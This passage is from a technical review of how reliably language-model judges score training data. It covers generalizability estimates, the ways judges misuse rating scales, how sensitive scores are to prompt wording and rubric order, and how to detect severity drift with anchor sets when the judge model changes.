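Even a random sample of 12 models would give an imprecise estimate. If severities follow a normal distribution, the usual 95% interval for the severity component runs from about 2,000 to 11,700. The dependability of a single call would be 0.64 at the lower end of that interval and 0.44 at the upper end. With fewer models, the interval becomes almost useless. In Kishore's example, with simulated ratings from three models, the upper end is about 200 times the lower end.

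The result also depends on which models count as possible raters. Anand estimated how reliably a single judge could rank AI systems on MT-Bench if it had unlimited questions. The reliability coefficient was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges and 0.80 without a deliberately weak model, an old one and a duplicate. The remaining six judges came from two companies, and Anand notes that they are "not independent draws" from a population of judges.

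In a separate test with open-weight judges, Anand found that models from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as models from the same family. A decision study based on a varied panel would then overstate the reliability a developer gets from using three models from one company. However, mixing families did not reduce the number of judges that Anand needed for a given reliability.

An alternative is to treat the models as fixed rather than as a sample. Messing does this because people choose judge models on purpose and seldom want to draw conclusions about models in general. Persistent differences in how the models score particular examples then count as signal. For a fixed panel of three models with the audit's average components, the generalizability coefficient rises from 0.88 to 0.96. But the higher coefficient shows only that the same panel would give similar scores if it rated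 the essays again. A developer who wants to know whether another reasonable choice of models would have selected the same data still needs the lower one.

Neither choice deals with errors that all the models share. Generalizability theory counts these errors as real differences in quality, as a Rasch analysis does. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated ratings, and it raised the apparent signal. Only comparing the gap between model and human scores with the length of each response revealed the preference; the reliability coefficients and the usual measures of agreement with human raters did not.

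Adding raters doesn't help with errors they share either. On one of Kohli's sets of sentence pairs, the majority vote of nine models was right 77.7% of the time, while the best single model was right 84.2% of the time. A decision study can predict how quickly a panel's average stabilizes as the panel grows, but not whether that average is correct.

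## Do language-model raters use the rating scale as intended?

A rater that is consistent and no stricter than average can still misuse the scale. It may avoid the ends, give nearly everything the same score, skip scores in the middle, or base several scores on one overall impression. Developers usually look for these faults in a histogram of the rater's scores, but a Rasch analysis can reveal some that a histogram doesn't show.

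| Fault | In a histogram | In a Rasch analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the extremes | A hump in the middle and thin ends | A low bottom threshold and a high top one, if thresholds can vary by rater |
| Piling scores on one value | One tall bar | A wide gap between the thresholds on either side of that score, and imprecise thresholds elsewhere |
| Thresholds out of order | Often a dip at a middle score | A threshold lower than the one before it |
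| Halo | Nothing unusual for any single dimension | Residuals that rise and fall together across dimensions |

Ratings may cluster in the middle of the scale because the examples are mediocre, so a researcher needs other ratings of the same examples, ideally spread evenly over the scale.

### Avoiding the ends

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) used 597 drawings from the Clock Drawing Test, which screens for cognitive impairment. A patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a trained person scores it from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The drawings came from a US survey of older people and included 100 for each human score from 1 to 5 and 97 with a score of 0. A rater that matched the human scores would therefore produce an almost flat histogram.

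GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the drawings from a written rubric, and models from all three companies gave too few 0s and 5s. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5. Gemini gave a 5 to only three of those 100. A common summary statistic, the share of scores within one point of the human score, does not show this problem. It was 92% for GPT-5 and 91% for the best of the image models that Zhang and colleagues had trained on human scores, although that image model had a smaller average error (0.52 points, compared with 0.67 for GPT-5).

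Some compression is unavoidable because any error on a 0 or a 5 must be toward the middle. The same limit applies to the trained model, so it is a useful comparison. Of GPT-5's scores, 34.0% were errors toward the middle, compared with 25.6% of the trained model's. For each extra point in the human score, GPT-5's average score rose by 0.049 points less than the trained model's. The extra compression is statistically significant but small on this measure.

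GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4, and to only 22 of those they had scored 5. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model can give a 5 but avoids doing so when a drawing deserves it. It seems more likely that GPT-5 couldn't tell the two groups apart, because a rater that saw the difference but seldom gave 5s would still give them more often to the better drawings.

The researchers then put 30 scored drawings in the prompt, five for each score, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The share of the best drawings that received a 5 rose from 22% to 52%, but the share of the worst that received a 0 rose only from 35% to 41%. When the researchers removed the medical language from the prompt, only 5% of the best drawings received a 5. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on 386 drawings from Thailand. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may learn people's aversion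 to extreme ratings from training on human preferences, but they did not test this. Judging drawings is very different from judging answers to instructions, so the effect may differ in size when models rate training data.

### How regression to the mean imitates central tendency

Compression can appear even when a rater uses the scale correctly. Suppose two people score the same essays from 1 to 5. Both average 3, their scores have the same spread, and the correlation between them is 0.7. If the relationship is linear, the essays that the first person scored 5 will have an average from the second person of

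$$3+0.7\times(5-3)=4.4$$

Suppose two people score the same essays from 1 to 5. The essays that the first person scored 5 average 4.4 from the second, and those the first person scored 1 average 1.6. This is regression to the mean, and the second person isn't avoiding the ends of the scale. An essay is more likely to get a 5 if the first person happened to overrate it, and the second person has no reason to repeat that mistake. The essays that the second person scored 5 would also average 4.4 from the first.

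Any study that sorts material by one human score and then averages a model's scores will show some compression for this reason. The clock study sorted its drawings this way, which is another reason to rely on its comparison with the trained model.

*LLM Judges as Raters* found what looked like severe compression in the judges' scores for its Portuguese essays, but each essay had only one human score, so it is impossible to tell how much of the pattern is regression to the mean. The judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of essays, as ranked by the human scores, and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth. They were 88 points too strict overall, so these averages are 150 points above and 128 points below what their overall severity would predict.

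The English essays allow a better check because they have two human scores. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges' scores with the second rater's. The first rater's mistakes affect which essays land in each group, but the second rater's and the judges' scores regress toward the mean equally, so this effect does not change the difference between them.

The results varied between the four sets of essays. On sets 1 and 7, all 11 judges became stricter relative to the second rater as the essays improved, by a median of 0.72 points on a 5-point range for set 1 and 3.28 points on a 12-point range for set 7. Set 2 showed no such compression. On set 8, which consists of long narratives, the judges became more lenient as the essays improved, by a median of 2.04 points on a 25-point range. Compression therefore occurs on some material, but a developer can't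 assume it will appear on a new dataset.

Even this check doesn't prove that a judge avoids the ends of the scale. A judge that picked scores at random from the whole scale would give weak and strong essays the same average, so its scores would look compressed on this check even though it used every score equally often. On sets 1 and 7, the judges may have avoided extreme scores, or they may have missed some of what the human raters valued. In either case, the best essays lost the most points relative to the human standard, which is the opposite of what is needed in a filter meant to keep the best examples.

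### Piling scores on one value

When Llama 3.3 70B rated AI responses to workplace tasks for Lyu and Thompson, it gave nearly all of them an 8 on a 9-point scale. On this scale, 7 means that a response is minimally sufficient without edits, 8 that it is of average quality and 9 that it is superior. This pattern is more extreme than central tendency, which still leaves some variation in the scores, and it explains why Llama could order so few of the pairs described earlier.

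Two other judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each rated all 45,796 responses and gave the top score of 9 to fewer than 0.05% of them, or at most 22 responses. A filter that kept only the top score, like the one in *DKL*, would have discarded almost all the data. The judges may have avoided the top score, or they may have been strict in general. GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 4.5, compared with about 7 for the workers, and a rater that strict would give few 9s even if it used the whole scale properly. A Rasch model with separate thresholds for each rater could distinguish between these explanations, which a histogram can't.

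Both the model and the material affect how much a judge bunches its scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared judges that scored candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, gave most solutions scores close to 10, while gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b used a wide range of scores. On the workplace tasks, however, gpt-oss-120b bunched its scores near the threshold for an acceptable response. A developer who checks a histogram of a judge's scores on mathematics should therefore check it again on other kinds of example.

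Bunching is a particular problem for preference pairs, because a tie gives no preferred response. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate responses one at a time and compared the scores with GPT-4's preferences. On a 1 to 5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in only 16.9%. The other pairs were ties or reversals, and the paper found that ties were frequent because scores clustered near the top of the scale. A rule that requires a 2-point gap, as in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, would discard even more pairs from judges like these.

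Language-model raters seem rarely to give every example the same score. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judges respond to reworded prompts, 13 of 25 judges used all five scores when they rated coherence, and the other 12 used four. Cong and colleagues checked that both their human and language-model raters used all five scores on news summaries. These checks rule out only the worst cases, since a judge could pass even if it used some scores only once in a thousand examples.

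### When thresholds are out of order

On a well-functioning scale, the category thresholds rise in order, so each score is the most likely one over some range of quality. This table shows what happens on a three-point scale when the thresholds don't rise in order, with the example's quality, the rater's severity and the difficulty all set to 0.

| Thresholds | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 3 |
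|---|---|---|---|
| −1, then 1 (in order) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 1, then −1 (out of order) | 42% | 16% | 42% |

With the second pair of thresholds, a 2 is never the most likely score, whatever the quality of the example, and the rater mostly chooses between 1 and 3. Better examples still get higher scores on average, so the scores may remain useful for ranking.

Sachdeva estimated the thresholds for nine language models that answered ten questions about each of 5,990 online comments. Nine of the questions had five possible answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The thresholds were in order for the questions on sentiment, respect, humiliation and whether the comment attacked or defended a group. Two other questions had one step out of order. The thresholds for the three most severe questions, on dehumanization, violence and genocide, had no overall order.

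The models' ratings nevertheless agreed well on some of these questions. On the smaller set of 70 comments, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.758 for violence and 0.723 for dehumanization, but only 0.547 for genocide. Agreement can be high even when thresholds are disordered. For example, if every model answers "strongly disagree" when asked whether one comment calls for violence and "strongly agree" for another, their ratings agree perfectly without any use of the middle answers.

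Part of the problem may be the questions. A comment usually either calls for killing people or doesn't, and it is unclear what "neither disagree nor agree" would mean. People also had trouble with these questions, and the human scale merges the five possible answers to each into two. The human scale also merges some of the answers to the questions on humiliation and on attacking or defending. The models' thresholds for those two questions were in order, so the models appear to have handled them better than people did. For training data, a criterion such as whether code passes its tests is probably better as a yes-or-no question than as a score from 1 to 5.

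### The same order with different spacing

In Sachdeva's comparison of a human-built scale with a model-built one, the severe questions were further apart on the models' scale, while the questions on respect, attack and insult had similar spacing on both. Two questions also ranked differently, with the general label "hate speech" lower on the models' scale than on the human one and "dehumanizing" higher.

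The models' scale and the human scale put the comments in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but the comments at the top could still differ. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a correlation of this size would mean that about 73% of the top tenth on one scale were also in the top tenth on the other. In that case, if a developer used the models' scale to remove the most hateful tenth of a dataset, about 27% of the removed comments would not be in the most hateful tenth on the human scale.

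### Does a 0 to 5 scale bring models closer to people?

Developers can choose the length of the scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks and covered tasks such as conversation, summarization and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike the Pearson correlation, falls when one group is stricter than the other.

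| Scale | Agreement between the human and model averages | Reliability of the human average | Reliability of the model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The 0 to 5 scale ranked first, but its lead over 0 to 100 is too small to mean much with 150 items. The weak result for 0 to 10 may be due more to the students than to the models. The models agreed with each other slightly better on that scale than on the others, while the reliability of the six male students' average fell from 0.904 to 0.836 and that of the six female students' average stayed at 0.93.

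The best scale also varied between tasks. Agreement on MT-Bench conversations was highest with 0 to 10 (0.570, compared with 0.517 for 0 to 5), and agreement on sentence similarity was highest with 0 to 100. Each comparison uses only 25 items. Li and colleagues also allowed fractional scores on every scale, so a rater using 0 to 5 could give a 3.7. Their experiment therefore tests the range of the numbers but not whether five whole-number scores work better than ten, which is the choice most people building data filters face.

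A second study, *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), found no generally best range. It tested small open-weight judges on several datasets, using scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 7, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. Across 30 combinations of judge and dataset, each range gave the highest rank correlation with human scores at least once. Over 24 combinations, a fixed 1 to 10 scale had a higher average correlation (0.181) than a fixed 1 to 5 scale (0.149), the reverse of what Li and colleagues found. The two studies measure different things, since a rank correlation is not affected by a judge's severity.

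One of those datasets, HelpSteer2, is real alignment data. It contains responses with human ratings, and developers use it to train reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. On HelpSteer2, the range of the scale made little difference to the best single judge, Gemma 2 9B. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.409 on the 1 to 5 scale and 0.385 on the 1 to 10 scale.

How the score was read from the model had a more consistent effect than the scale's range. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, and developers usually take the most likely one. Liu and colleagues found that in most cases the probability-weighted average of all the scores matched the human order more closely. When they trained a program to combine six judges, it reached a correlation of 0.310 with weighted averages and 0.263 with the most likely scores. Weighted averages can also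 separate examples that would otherwise tie. For instance, 8 may be the most likely score for two responses, but one has a 30% chance of a 9 and the other a 5% chance. Calculating these averages requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers.

### Does one impression drive several scores?

Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so a high correlation between a judge's scores for grammar and argument is not evidence of halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* therefore looked for halo in the residuals from a many-facet Rasch model, averaging the correlations between each judge's residuals on different skills. A positive average means that when the judge scored an essay higher than the model predicted on one skill, it tended to do the same on the others. Halo would cause this, but so would a considered opinion that the essay was better in every respect than the rest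 of the panel thought.

On the Portuguese essays, the 12 judges had an average halo of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite. Nobody knows which person marked which of these essays, so the preregistered comparison used the trained raters of two English sets. Their halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on set 7 and about 0.26 on set 8, and averaged 0.148 overall. The judges exceeded this by 0.116, just over the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. Because the comparison mixed two languages and two rubrics, the difference may not mean that language models show more halo than people.

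Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the same traits on the same English essays as the human raters, and analysed people and models together.

| Essay set | Judges: range | Judges: median | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed. On both sets, every judge's halo figure was at or below that of the more halo-prone human rater, and on set 7 it was also at or below that of the less halo-prone rater.

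The human raters' figures rose sharply between the two analyses, although their scores were the same. A likely reason is that 11 judges and only two people determined each essay's estimated quality in the joint analysis. If a person liked an essay more than the judges did, their residuals would be positive on every trait, and the analysis would count this as halo. The joint analysis may therefore make the judges look better than they are. Sunkavalli acknowledges running this check only after seeing the first result, and treats the question as unresolved.

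Asking for each score separately reduced the halo effect. When six of the cheaper judges scored 125 Portuguese essays with one call per skill instead of one call for all five skills, the median correlation between residuals fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The correlation fell for five of the six judges. Some of that drop may not be a reduction in halo, because random variation in a single call can push all five scores the same way, while separate calls vary independently. A lower correlation also doesn't show that the separate scores are more accurate.

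Separate calls use more compute, because the judge reads the example again for each dimension. They can also change a judge's severity. When Sachdeva asked the hate-speech questions one at a time, most models kept roughly the same severity, but MiniMax M2.5 moved from −0.40 to −1.03 logits. A developer who splits up a rating prompt to reduce halo should therefore check how many examples still pass the old cutoff.

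## How much do scores depend on the rating prompt?

Two developers who want the same kind of training example will probably word their rating prompts differently, and the prompts often produce different scores even when they set the same standard. One judge model changed nearly half its scores when researchers listed the same rubric from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 to 5.

### Which edits make a new instrument?

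A change in scores after an edit to the rating prompt is a fault only if the edit did not change the standard. Adding "the answer must cite a source" to a rubric should lower some scores. Researchers disagree about which other edits should affect scores.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues expect typos, extra line breaks and synonyms not to affect a judge's scores. They treat a full-sentence paraphrase or a reordered rubric as a new instrument that needs its own checks. Kishore accepts any wording that keeps the same rubric, scale and score descriptions.

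| Edit to the rating prompt | Choi and colleagues | Kishore |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, line breaks, synonyms | Same instrument | Same instrument |
| Reworded sentences, reordered rubric | New instrument | Same instrument |
| Added criterion | New instrument | New instrument |

Choi and colleagues justify the second row on the grounds that such edits change the scores substantially. This is a little circular, since the question is whether a judge's scores should change when the meaning doesn't. Kishore's rule is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether an arbitrary choice of wording determines what enters the dataset.

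Replacing the scores 1 to 5 with the letters E to A also keeps the meaning. But adding a reference answer gives the judge new information, so the new scores may simply be better.

### Prompt variants as exam questions

Choi and colleagues treat each example as a student and each version of the prompt as an exam question. They use four versions: the original, one with five misspelled words, one with up to three extra line breaks, and one with five verbs or adjectives replaced by synonyms. The graded response model, described earlier, has one latent quality for each example and a separate discrimination and set of thresholds for each version of the prompt.

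Some of the synonyms were not neutral. In the HelpSteer-2 prompt, "consistent" became "coherent" and "sophisticated" became "complex", although coherence and complexity were two of the qualities the judge had to score.

The first of their two measures is prompt consistency, $C_V$. For each version, they group the examples by score and find the variance of latent quality within each group. They add up these variances and divide by the number of different scores used, minus one. If $\mu_V$ and $\sigma_V$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four results, then

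$$C_V=\frac{\sigma_V}{\mu_V}$$

A low value means that all four versions sort the examples into similarly tight groups. The second measure, marginal reliability, is close to the separation reliability of a Rasch analysis:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{variance of the quality estimates}}{\text{variance of the quality estimates}+\text{average squared uncertainty}}$$

A judge passes if $C_V$ is at most 0.1 and $\rho$ is at least 0.7.

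### Are 0.1 and 0.7 sensible cutoffs?

The first measure can miss changes that matter for a data filter. Suppose a typo makes a judge score every example one point lower, and no example was already at the bottom of the scale. The groups still contain the same examples, so $C_V$ is 0, but far fewer examples may now reach a cutoff of 4.

It can also exaggerate a trivial change. Suppose a judge uses four different scores, and the variance within each group is 0.3. The formula gives 1.2 / 3 = 0.4. If the judge gives a fifth score to just one example under one version of the prompt, that new group has no variance, and the result for that version drops to about 1.2 / 4 = 0.3. This alone raises $C_V$ above 0.1, even if the dataset has thousands of examples.

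Choi and colleagues take the 0.1 cutoff from analytical chemistry and clinical epidemiology, where it applies to repeated measurements of one quantity, and use it to judge how much a variance differs between four prompts. Four values are also too few to estimate $C_V$ precisely. If the four variances were a random sample from a normal distribution, an observed $C_V$ of 0.10 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.37.

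The 0.7 cutoff for reliability is a convention in psychology. At that level, the typical error in an example's latent quality is still more than half the standard deviation of quality, which is a lot for a filter that decides on one example at a time. Reliability also depends on the scale. When the judges rated dialogue on 5 points instead of 3, it rose to at least 0.90 for every judge on all three criteria tested. Four nearly identical prompts, like repeated calls, do not provide independent evidence.

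A judge's scores can also stay stable under rewording because the judge ignores the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the rubrics for 1,000 medical conversations, so that a judge following them should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of responses from a Gemma model and 32.2% of those from a Llama model.

### How seven judges did

The first two columns under each measure are averages over several criteria. The third is the helpfulness score on HelpSteer-2, the alignment dataset.

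| Judge | $C_V$: summaries | $C_V$: dialogue | $C_V$: helpfulness | $\rho$: summaries | $\rho$: dialogue | $\rho$: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
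| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

No judge passed both cutoffs on every criterion. GPT-4o did best, passing on six of the 14 text criteria, and Qwen3 30B passed on none. A judge can have a good average but still do badly on one criterion. For example, Gemini's $C_V$ was 0.03 for helpfulness but 1.08 for complexity on the same dataset. On images, every $C_V$ was above the cutoff, ranging from 0.16 to 1.32, although reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96.

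Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to edits on text tasks. Their results support this for summaries, but Qwen3 235B did worse than the much smaller Qwen3 30B on dialogue and helpfulness.

Adding a detailed definition of each criterion to the dialogue prompt lowered the average $C_V$ for all seven judges, from 0.23 to 0.12 for GPT-4o but only from 0.29 to 0.28 for Llama 4 Scout. The definitions may have helped the judges, but the same number of edits also affected a smaller share of the longer prompt.

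### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

Larger edits change many individual scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), five judges scored responses from 1 to 5 at temperature 0. The baseline prompt listed the rubric from 1 to 5, used ordinary digits and had no reference answer. This table gives the percentage of scores that changed on the largest dataset, BiGGen Bench, which has 2,780 responses from language models.

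| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 28.6 | 46.2 | 31.0 |
| Rubric in random order | 22.6 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| Letters E to A as scores | 18.2 | 19.9 | 25.1 | 30.5 | 25.4 |
| Roman numerals as scores | 16.5 | 19.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 21.8 |
| Reference answer worth 5 | 45.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 35.4 |

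Most of the changes were small. With the rubric reversed, GPT-4o's scores moved by an average of 0.29 points over all responses, or 1.2 points among only the scores that changed. Some scores would have changed anyway, since judges can vary a little even at temperature 0, and the experiment had no control for this.

Changing the order and labels had little effect on the overall distribution of scores for any judge except Qwen3 8B. For the other judges, a fixed cutoff would therefore keep roughly the same number of examples under either prompt, but the examples themselves would differ.

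Agreement with human scores doesn't show which prompt is right. Reversing the rubric changed 46.2% of Qwen3 8B's scores, yet the model's rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522. A developer who compared the prompts only on correlation would consider them almost interchangeable. Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats such as a reversed rubric or letter grades, but the gains are small and vary by judge. They also advise against random order, although it gave GPT-4o its best correlation on this dataset among the prompts without a reference answer.

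The reference answer had a larger and more consistent effect. Using a reference answer that scored 5 points gave the highest agreement with human scores. When the reference answer scored 1 to 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to give responses a score close to that one. A developer who adds a mediocre answer to illustrate the scale may therefore pull other scores toward that answer's score.

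### Asking the questions in a different order

When a judge gives several scores in response to one prompt, the order of the questions can change its severity. Sachdeva reversed most of the hate-speech survey, so that the genocide question came first and the sentiment question came much later. Most of the nine models became more severe (they flagged less), and the change was statistically significant for four: Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B. These were the four least capable models by the study's index.

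For those four models, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor ranging from 1.31 (MiniMax M2.5) to 1.84 (gpt-oss-120b). A factor of 1.84 is 0.61 logits, which is more than half the gap between the most and least severe of the nine models. Reordering the questions can therefore change scores about as much as switching to another judge.

Besides changing the order of the questions, the reversed prompt left out an example that the original had included in its question about dehumanization. The last two questions stayed where they were. The test also used only 70 comments, with one answer per model, so it could have missed smaller effects in the other five models.

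### Rewording whole sentences

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested paraphrases of entire prompts. One paraphrase replaced "Is the response understandable?" with a question about whether the response was "clear and easy to comprehend". Five judges scored examples from 12 datasets under an original prompt and four paraphrases, at a temperature close to 0. People who compared the prompts rated how well they matched in the task they asked for, giving an average of 76 out of 100.

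When the researchers ran an unchanged prompt five times, Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two sets of ratings, was 0.89. Across the paraphrases, it averaged 0.40, with 0.69 for whether an answer followed from its evidence and 0.28 for general quality on a 1 to 10 scale. The same model could be stable on one task but not on another. For gpt-oss-120b, the judge in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, kappa was 0.85 for correctness and 0.28 for general quality.

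The 1 to 10 result may look worse than it is, because this kappa counts a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement. Ten freelancers who worked from the same paraphrases had a kappa of 0.80, but that figure was on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1, which may make them look more consistent than they were.

Measuring the effect of wording also requires separating it from a judge's ordinary inconsistency. Subtracting that inconsistency from the measured effect can make a very noisy judge look unaffected by wording because, as *JudgeSense* warns, a judge that already disagrees with itself has little agreement left to lose.

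Rewording the rubric can also change which judges are strictest. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 11 judges rescored some of the essays with a paraphrased rubric. Between the severity rankings under the two wordings, Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) was 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English. About three of the 55 pairs of judges therefore changed order in Portuguese, and about 12 did in English.

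The English rubric wasn't necessarily more fragile. Nine of the 11 judges had average severities between 16% and 22% of the score range on the English essays, so small shifts could reorder them. The gap between the strictest and most lenient judges on one English set fell from 33% to 26% of the range, a smaller change than one might expect from a tau of 0.56. Tau, like a correlation, also wouldn't change if every judge became stricter by the same amount.

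### Why the average effect of a prompt can look small

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, seem to contradict these results. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much each teacher's students had learned. The choice of prompt accounted for only 2% of the variation in the squared error, compared with 7% for the choice of model.

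The estimate for prompts is very uncertain (95% interval: 0 to 58%) and covers only effects that are the same for every model and transcript. Another 14% of the variation came from combinations of model, prompt and transcript, meaning that a prompt changed how well a particular model judged particular lessons. Hardy and Kim also standardized the scores first, which may have removed some differences in severity between prompts.

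*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that the effect of prompting strategy on scores varied by judge. Judge identity accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores and prompting strategy for 1.2%, but the interaction between them accounted for 5.6%. On mathematics, the interaction accounted for more of the variance (29.7%) than judge identity did (22.2%).

Suppose a new prompt makes one model a point stricter and another a point more lenient. The prompt's average effect across the two models is zero, but a developer who uses either one sees scores shift by a full point. For a pipeline with one judge, the prompt's effect therefore includes the interaction between the prompt and that model.

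The prompt's effect on accuracy can also depend on which judge and agent are paired. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that assess how AI agents use software tools, replaced a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction. For one pairing, agreement with the correct labels fell by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points, whereas changing the temperature moved it by at most 0.6. The effect differed for other pairings, and on hard cases the one-sentence instruction could even raise agreement.

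### Is one prompt a sample or the whole instrument?

In generalizability theory, the analyst can treat rating prompts, like models, as a random sample or as fixed. A prompt is part of a random sample if the developer would have accepted many other wordings, and fixed if only scores from its exact wording matter.

The components from Kishore's simulated ratings show how much this choice matters. The middle row is calculated from those components, and all figures are for a single call.

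| What should stay the same if the rating is repeated? | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the prompt | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| The model, but not the prompt | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Treating the prompt as fixed makes sense when the developer uses it to rate the whole pool and sets the cutoff from the resulting scores. The scores then share one standard, even if it is arbitrary. Any later edit to the prompt, including a translation, creates a new instrument, and the old cutoff may no longer fit.

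Treating prompts as random makes sense when the developer claims that the selected examples are good, not just that this prompt scored them highly, because that claim should hold if the wording changes. In Kishore's data, scores from two wordings with the same model would correlate at about 0.84. If the scores were normally distributed, only about 61% of the top tenth under one wording would also be in the top tenth under the other.

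You can't estimate how much scores depend on the prompt's wording by calling the judge repeatedly with one prompt. In Zhu's simulations, a judge that always gave the same score for a given wording still had a dependability of only 0.865 when the wording varied.

The developer needs to pilot several prompts, even if only one of them will be used to rate the full dataset. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm beforehand that the wordings all mean the same thing. Nearly identical wordings would hide the effect of wording, and changes to the rubric would exaggerate it. With four wordings, the 95% interval for differences in severity between prompts ran from 0.016 to 0.996 squared points, which is too wide to be of much use.

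If the pilot shows that the wordings differ mainly in severity, the developer can choose one and set a cutoff for it. If the wordings rank the examples differently, changing the cutoff won't resolve the disagreement. In Kishore's data, averaging over four wordings raised generalizability to other prompts and models from 0.74 to 0.84, but required four times as many ratings.

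## Does the scale hold when the rating model is replaced?

A developer can keep the same rating prompt for years, but not the same model. Anthropic alone released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, and providers withdraw old versions. Amazon's platform, for example, withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 during the essay audit. A large dataset may therefore mix scores from several versions of the rating model.

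Human raters' severity also drifts, but usually in small steps. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022), ten people marked the same 134 essays over four days, each in a random order. One rater's severity fell from 0.44 to −0.02 over the first three days, on a scale where the writers' abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. Most of the other raters barely changed. Because severity usually changes little from day to day, dynamic Rasch models like Uto's estimate each day's severity partly from the day before. A language model's severity can jump when the provider updates the model, so it is safer to treat each version as a new rater.

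Scores can also fall because the examples got worse, for instance because the model writing them makes more mistakes. Checking new examples by hand only partly settles which has happened. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge whose developers have people relabel about 300 items a week, mostly newer ones. This can reveal that the judge's ratings have started to diverge from people's, but not whether the judge changed or the new items are of a kind it always rated inaccurately.

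### Rescoring the same examples

An anchor set separates the two explanations because its examples never change.

| What changed | Scores on new examples | Scores on the anchor set |
|---|---|---|
| The data got worse | Fall | Stay the same |
| The judge became stricter | Fall | Fall |
| Both | Fall | Fall |

Apart from random variation between calls, the anchor scores change only when the judge changes. But when they fall, the data may have got worse as well, and the developer can't tell until the judge's scores are back on a known scale.

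Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, built a continuous monitor on this principle and tested it on HelpSteer2, the alignment dataset with human ratings. Each test stream had 1,200 responses, with any change starting after the first 300. At every fifth response, the current judge also rescored one of 200 anchors. For each of the five scoring dimensions, the monitor keeps a running product:

$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(\bar g-g_i)\bigr)$$

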